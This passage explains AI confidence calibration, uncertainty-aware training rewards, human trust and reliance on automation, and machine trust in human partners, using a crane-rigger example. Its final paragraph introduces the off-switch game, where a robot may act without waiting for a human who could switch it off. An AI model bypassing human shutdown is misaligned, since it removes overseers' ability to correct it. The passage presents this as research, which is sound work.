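The Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 that the model would have got by stating 50% every time. But the AUROC was 0.71, almost the same as for the crane in the earlier table. Four of the 17 problems that the model rated at 0.75 or higher were solved, compared with five of the other 70. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes, but they suggest that the ratings could help a mathematician choose which problem to try first. The ratings would be much less useful to a rigger, who needs to know whether the probability is above a certain level rather than which of several lifts is the most promising.

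When a decision requires high confidence, calibration at the top of the scale matters most, and an average error can hide differences there. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports nearly equal average errors for the three best-calibrated models in a test of filling gaps in proofs: 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. But at the highest confidence level, the error was under 0.01 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Opus and 0.12 for Gemini. A user who acts only on the highest-confidence answers would be fairly safe with GPT-5.2 on this task but not with Gemini.

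### Training models to state their uncertainty

Reasoning training usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing, as the scoring of most tests does. Confidence targets discourage guessing, but each target sets only one threshold for answering. In April 2026, the MIT News article *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* described a method that trains a model to report a probability, which a user can compare with the confidence the stakes require.

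The method comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence q. Its reward is the usual 1 or 0 minus the squared gap between q and that result, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

If a model's average score is 2pq − q², where p is its chance of being right and q is the confidence it states, the score is highest when q = p. A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average by stating 70%, but 0.40 by stating 100% and 0.45 by stating 50%. A model that states its true probability scores p² on average, so it also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

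That second property does not hold for every penalty that encourages honest probabilities. The logarithmic score, for example, grows without limit as the confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1. With this penalty, a model that correctly stated a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which would score 0. The squared penalty never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer, so a model gains nothing by doing this.

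Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training left a calibration error of 0.37, and the new reward reduced this to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%). After ordinary training, the AUROC was 0.50, so the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The new reward raised it to 0.69. Instructing the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

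MIT News reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%, which matches this result. The improvement was smaller on six other sets of questions that the model had not trained on. The untrained model had an error of 0.40, ordinary training raised it to 0.46, and the new reward lowered it to 0.21. That error is still too large for a rigger who needs 0.9, since a stated 0.95 might correspond to a success rate of about 0.75. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses a similar reward but also draws on the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

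### Whether people can correct a miscalibrated signal

If a system's confidence figures are consistently too high, its users might learn to discount them. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, a participant watched moving dots for one second, saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots along with its stated confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by using the feedback after each trial to learn what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence signal.

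| Signal | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Over-confident | 55% | 87% |
| Under-confident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence meant probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People thus learned to read over-confident and under-confident signals as well as standard ones. The reversed signal was much harder. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed had mostly stopped paying attention to the confidence figures, while those who succeeded had learned to read them backwards.

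Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model based on *log-odds*. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80% and about 2.2 at 90%. In their model, a person converts the AI's stated confidence c into a perceived accuracy v by

log-odds of v = b + w × log-odds of c.

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence. At the start, b averaged about 0.6, so people read a stated 50% as 65%. After each trial, both numbers shift in proportion to how surprising the result was. With the over-confident AI, b fell to −1.9 and w rose to nearly 3.

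These results are encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The confidence figures separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of the trials correctly, and the figures from real models separate them far less well. Participants also saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. A rigger working with a crane that fails once in 20 lifts would see two or three failures in 50 lifts, too few to learn how success varies with stated confidence, so the site manager's table would be more useful than the rigger's own experience.

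More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty figures. The others saw a single figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or shading that marked uncertain words.

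People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no figures (73% compared with 67%). Those who saw figures for each step were no more likely to agree, but they followed fewer links, made fewer web searches and felt less sure of their own answers. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% and did not differ significantly between the groups. The AI's confidence figures were often too high even when its answer was wrong, which may be why they did not help. The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the study cannot separate the effect of detail from that of method. Still, it suggests that displaying uncertainty can discourage people from checking an answer without making them better at judging it.

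### Combining two judgements

Even when a machine's stated confidence is well calibrated, a person with their own opinion must decide how much it adds. Suppose a rigger and a crane's software both judge whether a load is balanced, and that the two answers were equally likely before either made an assessment. Each now gives an 80% probability that the load is balanced, and each is right 80% of the time when giving that figure.

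Suppose a person and a machine are each 80% confident in the same conclusion, which means odds of 4 to 1. If their judgements rest on independent evidence and the starting odds were even, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if both rest on the same photograph, the second judgement adds nothing, and the probability is still 80%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent, known as *correlation neglect*, counts the shared part twice.

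*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the cases between these extremes. It treats evidence as separate *cues*, each of which points towards one of two answers. A cue's *log-likelihood ratio* is the logarithm of its probability if one answer is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Each party adds up the log-likelihood ratios of its own cues. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the total equals that party's log-odds. The *overlap* λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has.

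If the parties are equally capable, each has the same expected strength of evidence τ. The sum of their log-odds then averages 2τ in the direction of the true answer, with a variance of 4τ(1 + λ), because shared cues make the two totals rise and fall together. From these two quantities, the correct combined log-odds works out as the sum divided by 1 + λ. In the example, each party's log-odds is ln 4, or about 1.386, and half the evidence is shared, so the result is

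(1.386 + 1.386) / 1.5 ≈ 1.85,

which corresponds to about 86%. With a required confidence of 0.9, the rigger should hold, although the calculation that ignores the overlap would have said to commit. For two judgements of 80% to reach 0.9 together, the overlap can be no more than about 26%. With half the evidence shared, each party would need to be about 84% sure.

Miscalibration reduces the figure further. If the software is right only 70% of the time when it states 80%, the combined probability with half the evidence shared is about 82%. Combining the two estimates can also count background knowledge twice. Suppose both parties know that 80% of loads on this site are balanced, and each becomes 90% sure after finding independent evidence. Multiplying their odds of 9 to 1 gives 81 to 1, or 99%, but this includes the background odds of 4 to 1 twice. Dividing by 4 once gives about 20 to 1, or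 95%.

In practice, the rigger cannot count cues and can only estimate the overlap. A reasonable start is to ask what each judgement is based on. A camera that views the load from the same side as the rigger probably captures much of the evidence the rigger sees, while a sensor that measures the tension in each cable probably captures little of it.

### When assistance helps and when it hurts

People do not usually combine evidence ideally, so Kong and colleagues add two numbers to describe how a person does it. *Awareness* is the share of the true overlap that the person allows for, from 0 (correlation neglect) to 1. The *weight on the AI* is measured relative to the weight a rational person with the same awareness would give it. The paper calls this weight "trust", but it is closer to reliance.

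A person with full awareness who gives the AI its proper weight is called *Bayes-rational* in the paper. In the model, such a person working with an AI is always at least as accurate as either would be alone. Real teams can fall into any of three regions:

- *complementarity*, where the team is more accurate than either party alone;
- *impairment*, where the person would do better without the AI;
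- *automation*, where the AI would do better without the person.

The boundaries depend on the overlap and on how capable the AI is. The table applies the model's formulas to a person who is right 80% of the time alone. It leaves out any overlap, so the AI gets the full weight of independent evidence.

| Overlap | Person alone is best if the AI's accuracy is below | AI alone is best if its accuracy is above |
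|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never | 92% |
| 0.5 | never | 86% |
| 0.75 | 72% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 81% |

When a person and an AI share most of their evidence, the team outperforms each of them alone only if they are almost equally accurate. A weaker AI hurts the team because the person counts the shared evidence twice and learns little that is new. With a stronger AI, the person gives their own evidence too much weight, so the team does worse than the AI would alone.

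Giving the AI less weight has mixed effects. If the person halves the weight, an AI with an overlap of 0.9 does harm only when its accuracy is below 74%, instead of 77%. But at an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone is more accurate than the team once its accuracy passes 84%, instead of 86%. So for someone who ignores overlap, some under-weighting protects against a weak AI that repeats what the person already knows, but it also wastes part of a strong AI's evidence.

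### What workers did with AI advice

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an existing study in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They used the part of the data in which workers answered alone first, then saw the AI's response and answered again. Removing cases in which the AI did not settle on an answer left 315 workers and 2,199 pairs of answers.

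| | Worker and AI together | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Across both models, assistance raised workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%. But GPT-4o alone was significantly better than workers with GPT-4o, which puts that pairing in the automation region. The difference between workers with Llama and Llama alone was small enough to be due to chance, so that pairing lies near the boundary between complementarity and automation.

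Workers gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight that a Bayes-rational person would have given it. But the researchers measured the strength of that evidence by how often the AI got each question right in up to 50 attempts, while a worker saw only one response and could not know that rate. Workers who couldn't tell which questions the AI was good at had some reason to be cautious on all of them.

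The estimated overlap was small, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. With so little overlap, the data could not show precisely how well workers allowed for it, but they ruled out the possibility that workers ignored it completely. ChatBench is a better test of how much weight people give an AI than of the double counting that makes the model distinctive.

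The researchers also simulated a rule meant to weigh the two answers better whenever a worker and the AI disagreed. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of these cases, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised the team's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The rule used only the worker's confidence and the AI's success rate on each question, whereas workers could also read the AI's reasoning and sometimes notice that it was wrong. Reading the reasoning seems to have helped more with the weaker model.

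### Whether human–AI teams beat the better member

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The combination usually did better than the person alone, but on average it did worse than whichever party was better alone. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI tended to help, and when the AI was better, adding a person tended to hurt. The combination lost accuracy on decisions but did relatively better at creating content such as text or images.

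In Kong and colleagues' model, a team that weighs all its evidence properly cannot do worse than its better member, so they attribute any loss to how the person combines the evidence. The meta-analysis fits the model's automation region well, since people who give a stronger AI too little weight pull the team below the AI's own level. It gives less support to the impairment region, where a weaker AI would make people worse. Other explanations are possible. People may lack the time to consider the advice or be unable to tell how good it is, but the model assumes that they know how capable both parties are.

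ChatBench also shows why the choice of comparison matters. Workers with GPT-4o were far more accurate than workers alone but 3.3 points less accurate than GPT-4o alone. This would be a loss by the meta-analysis's measure, although a worker who had to make the decision would be much better off with the AI than without it. The person can be taken out only if the AI can do the whole task and someone has already established that it performs better. Neither condition is met in the lift, where the crane cannot release the restraint.

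In the simulation on ChatBench, even with better weights, the team with GPT-4o reached only 87.7%, just short of the AI's 88.4%. Correcting how much people rely on a strong AI recovered most of the loss, but it did not make the team better than the AI. To outperform the AI, the person needs relevant knowledge that the AI lacks and must recognise when it matters.

Under this model, a different way to raise the combined confidence is therefore to choose machines that supply evidence people lack. In the rigger's case, reducing the overlap from a half to a quarter would raise the combined confidence from 86% to just over 90%, which is enough to commit, even if neither the rigger nor the crane became more accurate.

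## How people come to trust a machine too much or too little

A rigger could use the crane's record to work out how much to trust it, but few people do this. People's trust mostly rises and falls with what they see a machine do. Whether they use the machine depends partly on how well they think they could do the job themselves.

### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could run each of two pumps and a heater automatically or by hand, and they rated their trust after each of 60 trials. Trust rose slowly while everything worked, but dropped sharply on each of the two trials when a pump failed to respond accurately.

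Lee and Moray proposed that whether operators choose automatic or manual control depends on their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own ability to run the plant. In a 1994 follow-up, they found that people used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence and took manual control when it did not, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021).

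In the rigger's rule, self-confidence affects v, the value of the fallback. Someone who trusts a controller at 70% has little reason to use it if they expect to succeed 80% of the time by hand, but good reason if they expect to succeed half the time. Overconfidence in oneself can therefore cause disuse, even when trust in the machine is accurate. The rigger can't lift the load by hand, so self-confidence matters less for the lift than for judgements the rigger could make alone, such as whether the load is balanced.

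Trust seems to have a stronger effect on how people divide work when their partner is a machine. *The dynamics of trust*, which reports two simulated process-control experiments, found that trust was also linked to task allocation with human partners, but more weakly. In 1996, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported that any sign of incompetence reduced operators' trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output, and that distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component.

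### How far each success or failure moves trust

Yang and colleagues measured changes in trust one trial at a time. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and later tested their memory of them in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

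| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice reduced participants' trust in the aid less when they ignored it and answered correctly. This is *outcome bias*, judging a decision by its result, and it is a poor guide to reliability because the aid was equally wrong whether or not the participant answered correctly. Similarly, a rigger may lose too little trust in a crane after a safety line catches a falling load. Good advice raised trust more when participants had first been wrong, so trust in the aid and self-confidence are probably not independent.

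Despite these biases, people ended up trusting the more accurate aids more. Trust averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

### Trust as a weighted count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

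trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent a person's initial attitude toward the machine. If both parameters start at 1 and both weights are 1, the formula gives the Bayesian mean for a track record under a uniform prior.

To illustrate the model, Guo and Yang set w_s to 20 and w_f to 50. Suppose a rigger with these weights starts at α = 95 and β = 5, then sees a success, a failure and another success.

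| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Success | 115 | 5 | 0.958 |
| Failure | 115 | 55 | 0.676 |
| Success | 135 | 55 | 0.711 |

With L = 9, the required confidence is 0.9, so the rigger commits at first but not after the failure. Bringing trust back to 0.9 would then take 19 successes in a row, but a rigger who holds every time sees no lifts. Under-trust can therefore last indefinitely once a person stops using the machine, whereas the next failure can correct over-trust.

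The large drop after a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the rigger overreacts. If both weights were 20, the failure would still have reduced trust from 0.958 to 0.821, a drop about 16 times the size of the rise before it. When trust is already high, the rigger expects success, so a failure changes trust more. With equal weights, the ratio of the fall to the rise from the same starting point is α/β, which is 3 when trust is 0.75. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, failures moved trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as far as successes in the two comparisons that kept the participant's own answers the same. Participants who gave failures no extra weight could have produced a similar ratio. Estimating the weights themselves gives better evidence of a bias against failures, and Guo and Yang found that w_f was generally larger than w_s.

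Unequal weights matter in the long run. If the machine's reliability r stays the same, trust settles at

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f).

A crane that succeeds 95% of the time is reliable enough for L = 9, but the rigger's trust in it settles at 0.884, just below the required 0.9. The crane would have to succeed almost 96% of the time for this rigger to keep committing.

The model can also produce over-trust. After 95 successful lifts and five failures, the rigger's trust is 0.887, and one more failure reduces it by only 0.02. If the crane then develops a fault and fails in ten of the next 20 lifts, trust is still 0.74. Real people might react faster to a sudden change. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's reliability is constant, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

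Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who had each worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials, watching for threats. To predict each person's trust, the model used data from the other 38, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model, which they had adapted to use the same information. Most people's trust settled down as the model predicts, but some people's kept fluctuating, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout. Better performance by the drones would probably have done little to raise those four people's trust.

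A later model, *TIP* (2023), accounts for trust in a robot passing from one person to another. It assumes that teammates tell each other truthfully how much they trust the robot.

### Beliefs that do not visibly change

In the beta model, trust changes a little after every trial, but people's reports often do not change at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. In each trial, a participant decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was right, and then reported how likely the AI was to be right in future. Over the 7,200 trials, 67.3% of reports were identical to the previous one.

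Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in people's reported beliefs with those a Bayesian would make. On average, people's beliefs moved about half as far (a slope of 0.494). Among only the reports that changed, the slope was 0.949, close to the Bayesian value of 1. The low average therefore comes largely from the many reports that did not change, rather than from everyone moving a little too cautiously. The researchers do not conclude that people are nearly Bayesian once they react, because leaving out the unchanged reports naturally makes the response look stronger. They also note that some people may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to report it.

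People were more likely to change their reported estimates when the AI's result surprised them more. Some people never changed theirs, even though the feedback they received was about as far from their beliefs as everyone else's, so a lack of surprises does not explain why they didn't. Both groups' estimates were off by about 30 percentage points at the start. By the end of the tasks, the error was still about 30 points for the people who never changed their estimates, but had fallen to 21 points for the others.

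Two separate problems can arise when a rigger sees the crane fail. The rigger may not revise their trust in it, or may revise it but carry on as before from habit. Biswas and colleagues mention the second possibility but did not measure it.

### Why a good alarm can seem untrustworthy

People can trust an alarm in two ways, by acting when it sounds and by carrying on when it is silent. In the early 2000s, the researcher Joachim Meyer called the first *compliance* and the second *reliance*, though both involve relying on the alarm in the wider sense of the word. The same alarm can deserve very different levels of trust in the two cases.

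Suppose one crane lift in 1,000 would fail. An alarm sounds before 99% of the lifts that would fail, but also before 1% of those that would succeed. Over 100,000 lifts, we would expect 99 correct alarms, 999 false alarms and one missed failure.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Lift would fail | 99 | 1 |
| Lift would succeed | 999 | 98,901 |

Most of these alarms are false, as Parasuraman and Riley warned about alarms for rare dangers. Only 99 of the 1,098, or about 9%, are correct, while silence is correct in all but one of 98,902 cases. When the alarm sounds, the lift still has a 91% chance of success, so by the rigger's rule committing is worthwhile if L is below about 10. Ignoring the alarm is therefore reasonable at L = 9 but a serious mistake at L = 99.

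People who have no experience with an alarm tend to trust it too much because they give too little weight to how common or rare the event is, an error called *base-rate neglect*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Many people, including physicians, give a much higher figure because they confuse it with the 80% detection rate.

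Experience can also make people trust a machine too little. There is a 39% chance that the crane's first ten alarms will all be false. If the rigger updates trust in the alarm with weights of 20 for a correct alarm and 50 for a false one, that trust settles at about 4%, less than half of what the alarm warrants. The rigger would then ignore the alarm whenever L is below about 25, although it is worth obeying once L exceeds about 10.

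The alarm's accuracy also changes with conditions. If one lift in 20 would fail in strong gusts, an alarm with the same detection and false-alarm rates is right 84% of the times it sounds. A rigger who learned to ignore it in still air may keep ignoring it in gusts, when it deserves far more trust. False alarms can also make people less willing to depend on a system when it is silent, even though a false alarm is not a missed danger. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found this effect in experiments published in 2007.

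### Advice that leans one way

Developers can introduce a similar problem through the data they use to train a system. Von Felten and colleagues built two versions of an AI that diagnosed invented patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue. One version learned from equal numbers of each disease. The other had *class imbalance*: about nine in ten of its training cases were dengue, so it suggested dengue too often. Forty-six people in the United Kingdom diagnosed 60 patients with each version, first alone and then with the AI's advice. The researchers chose these patients so that both versions were right exactly half the time.

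When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 55% of the time with the balanced version but only 12% of the time with the unbalanced one. With the unbalanced version, they more often kept a right answer when the AI was wrong (75% compared with 58%). Von Felten and colleagues conclude that people noticed the pattern of errors and then rejected good advice along with bad.

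Another explanation is that participants were using the base rates in their instructions, which described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. Given those rates, it was sensible to doubt an AI that kept suggesting dengue, but in the experiment this caution led participants to reject many correct diagnoses.

People still seemed to absorb some of the bias. Over the trials with the unbalanced version, they increasingly chose dengue even before seeing its advice. This suggests that a person can distrust a machine's advice each time and still learn its bias. The finding is tentative because the researchers decided to look at changes over time only after registering their plan. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report that warnings about AI errors reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases in three experiments set in a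 medical context.

### When advice replaces "I don't know"

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated aid suggests without properly weighing other evidence. Most studies measure it by counting wrong answers, but users also need to recognise when neither their own answer nor the aid's is certain enough to act on. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects people's willingness to hold back an answer.

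In five experiments, 3,132 people were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline to answer any question. Some could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked questions that the model almost always got wrong. In the last three experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

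| Experiment | No money at stake, without AI | No money at stake, with AI | Money at stake, without AI | Money at stake, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: also asked for confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

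People with access to AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the conditions without money at stake, they were right 9% of the time, compared with 28% for people without AI. So the advice must have led people away from right answers they would otherwise have given, as well as replacing "I don't know" with wrong guesses. In the second experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100.

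Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people more willing to decline, and that AI advice would weaken this effect. In the third experiment, people did decline somewhat more often when money was at stake, but AI advice did not significantly weaken the effect of money in any of the three experiments. With money at stake, participants asked for advice less often and gave more right answers when they had access to it.

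When gains and losses are equal, answering requires 50% confidence. In the second experiment, participants with AI reported an average confidence of 74 when money was at stake, so choosing to answer was consistent with their beliefs. They erred mainly by trusting the AI too much, not by failing to weigh the stakes. In the fourth experiment, the group averages imply a loss of about 39 cents over six questions with AI and 4 cents without it.

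These results don't show what happens when an AI is usually right. Participants may have trusted this AI because other uses of AI had served them well. Some newer models often got all but the hardest film questions right, so expecting a useful answer was reasonable. But participants had little chance to discover that this AI was different. The crane's software could create the same problem if it always displays a verdict on whether the load is balanced, even with almost no evidence.

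### When other people can see the reliance

People can also use a machine too little while trusting it the right amount. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), the reason was concern about how they would look. Almog hired 450 American freelancers to sort images. The workers answered alone, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. They knew that a human-resources specialist would assess them and that the best would be offered more work at twice the pay. For some workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

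Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Accuracy was also lower when switching was visible, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at choosing which advice to follow. Visibility gave them no new information about the AI, and so no reason to trust it less, but it meant that relying on the AI could reflect badly on them.

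The effect persisted even though all the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate the workers would be in the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist had been assured of their good record did not remove it either. When Almog let workers choose which of their qualities to highlight in public feedback, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled if the feedback would also reveal their use of AI. They apparently feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of themselves.

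Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another. They penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended only on their partner's accuracy. A rigger may face similar pressure if colleagues think it timid to obey the crane's alarm.

### When people over-rely and when they under-rely

Almog also cites studies of hiring, radiology and pretrial courts in which professionals underused AI recommendations. Researchers often call this *algorithm aversion*, a term from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. In them, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better.

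In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, so aversion is not people's general attitude to algorithms. The preference was weaker among experts and when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Both results fit Lee and Moray's account, in which seeing errors lowers trust in the machine and expertise raises confidence in oneself.

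Automation bias is more likely when people know little about the question, cannot easily check the answer and have not seen the machine fail. All three were broadly true of the film questions. Algorithm aversion is more likely after people see the machine make errors, especially ones they think they would have avoided. Higher stakes can reduce automation bias, as they did to some extent in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. An audience can make people more likely to under-use the machine.

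Whether people see the AI's answer before giving their own may also matter. Participants in the film experiments could do so, but people had to answer alone first in the studies by Almog and by von Felten and colleagues, and in the ChatBench data, where workers gave the AI's evidence less than a third of its proper weight. They may have been reluctant to give up an answer they had already committed to. But the studies also differed in their subjects, in how often the AI was right and in what people already knew, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the order.

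People can be selective about advice and still use too little of it. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people had seven artificial advisers and used their advice less than they could have. Similarly, a rigger may know which of several sensors is the most reliable and still give its readings too little weight.

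## How a machine should judge the human it works with

The crane's software has the rigger's problem in reverse. Before it commits, it needs the probability that the rigger will release the restraint in time, and that depends on several things about the rigger:

- *Skill at this task.* A rigger who is quick with steel beams may be slow with glass panels.
- *Attention now.* The same rigger may be talking to someone on the radio.
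- *Intention.* A rigger who could release the load may have decided to wait for the wind to drop.
- *The chance that an instruction is mistaken.* The rigger may signal for a lift while the restraint is still fastened.

Other evidence can change the last estimate a good deal. Suppose riggers signal too early, with the load still fastened, once in 100 lifts. A sensor on the restraint reports "fastened" in 90% of those cases, but also in 2% of the cases where the load is free. Most of these reports are false, as with other alarms for rare dangers. But after such a report, the chance that the rigger is wrong rises from 1% to 31%. Confidence in the signal is then 0.69, so a crane that needs 0.9 should hold.

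### Artificial trust

Researchers call a machine's estimate of a partner's trustworthiness *artificial trust*. The subject is fairly new. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla, 2020) noted that most research had looked only at people's trust in machines, and proposed a model that tracks trust on both sides in real time.

Most models of a machine's trust in humans distinguish competence (whether the person can do the task) from willingness (whether they will). Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, divide these further into ability, benevolence and integrity, which they take from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's work on trust in organisations. A machine cannot observe these qualities directly, so it has to infer them from behaviour.

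To find out which behaviour is informative, the researchers had 54 people each spend ten minutes fetching products in a simulated supermarket for two software agents. Players could help only one agent at a time. They could also give up on a product or lie by reporting a delivery they had not made. A lie earned the player the usual 10 personal points but cost the team 5. The researchers inferred ability from the time and moves a player needed, benevolence from whether the player favoured one agent, and integrity from lies, abandoned tasks and unequal treatment of the agents. They compared these measures with the players' self-ratings and task success.

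All three kinds of cue had some bearing on trustworthiness, but the players' strategies and how they weighed gains against losses mattered more. A machine might therefore predict a person better by working out what they stand to gain or lose than by rating their character. The evidence is preliminary, since the researchers recruited mostly through their own contacts and some of the measures are ambiguous. For example, giving up counted against a player's integrity, though it could also show a lack of skill.

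A machine can also use artificial trust to help decide who does what. *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) gives each task to the person or robot with the highest expected total reward, which is the reward for the task multiplied by the machine's trust in that party, minus the cost of using that party. Suppose a task is worth 10. A robot succeeds 80% of the time at a cost of 1, and a person succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 3. The expected total rewards are 7 for the robot and 6 for the person, so the robot gets the task although it is less reliable.

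Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, want machines to consider people's preferences too, for instance by taking on the tasks that a person least wants to do. They designed a simulated search-and-rescue experiment to test this but had not yet run it. They do not specify how much artificial trust a machine should need before it leaves a task to a person. The required confidence L/(L + G) is one answer, if the designers can give values for L and G.

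A machine's estimates of how trustworthy a person is are hard to check, because there is no independent measure of trustworthiness. The estimates can also affect the person's behaviour. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues cite evidence that a machine's malfunctions make people less willing to collaborate with it, and warn that telling people they have a low rating may damage their trust in the machine.

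### The off-switch game

A machine that has doubts about a person must also decide whether to let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this decision using a robot that is designed to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot has a plan that may be good or bad for the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either approve it or switch the robot off.

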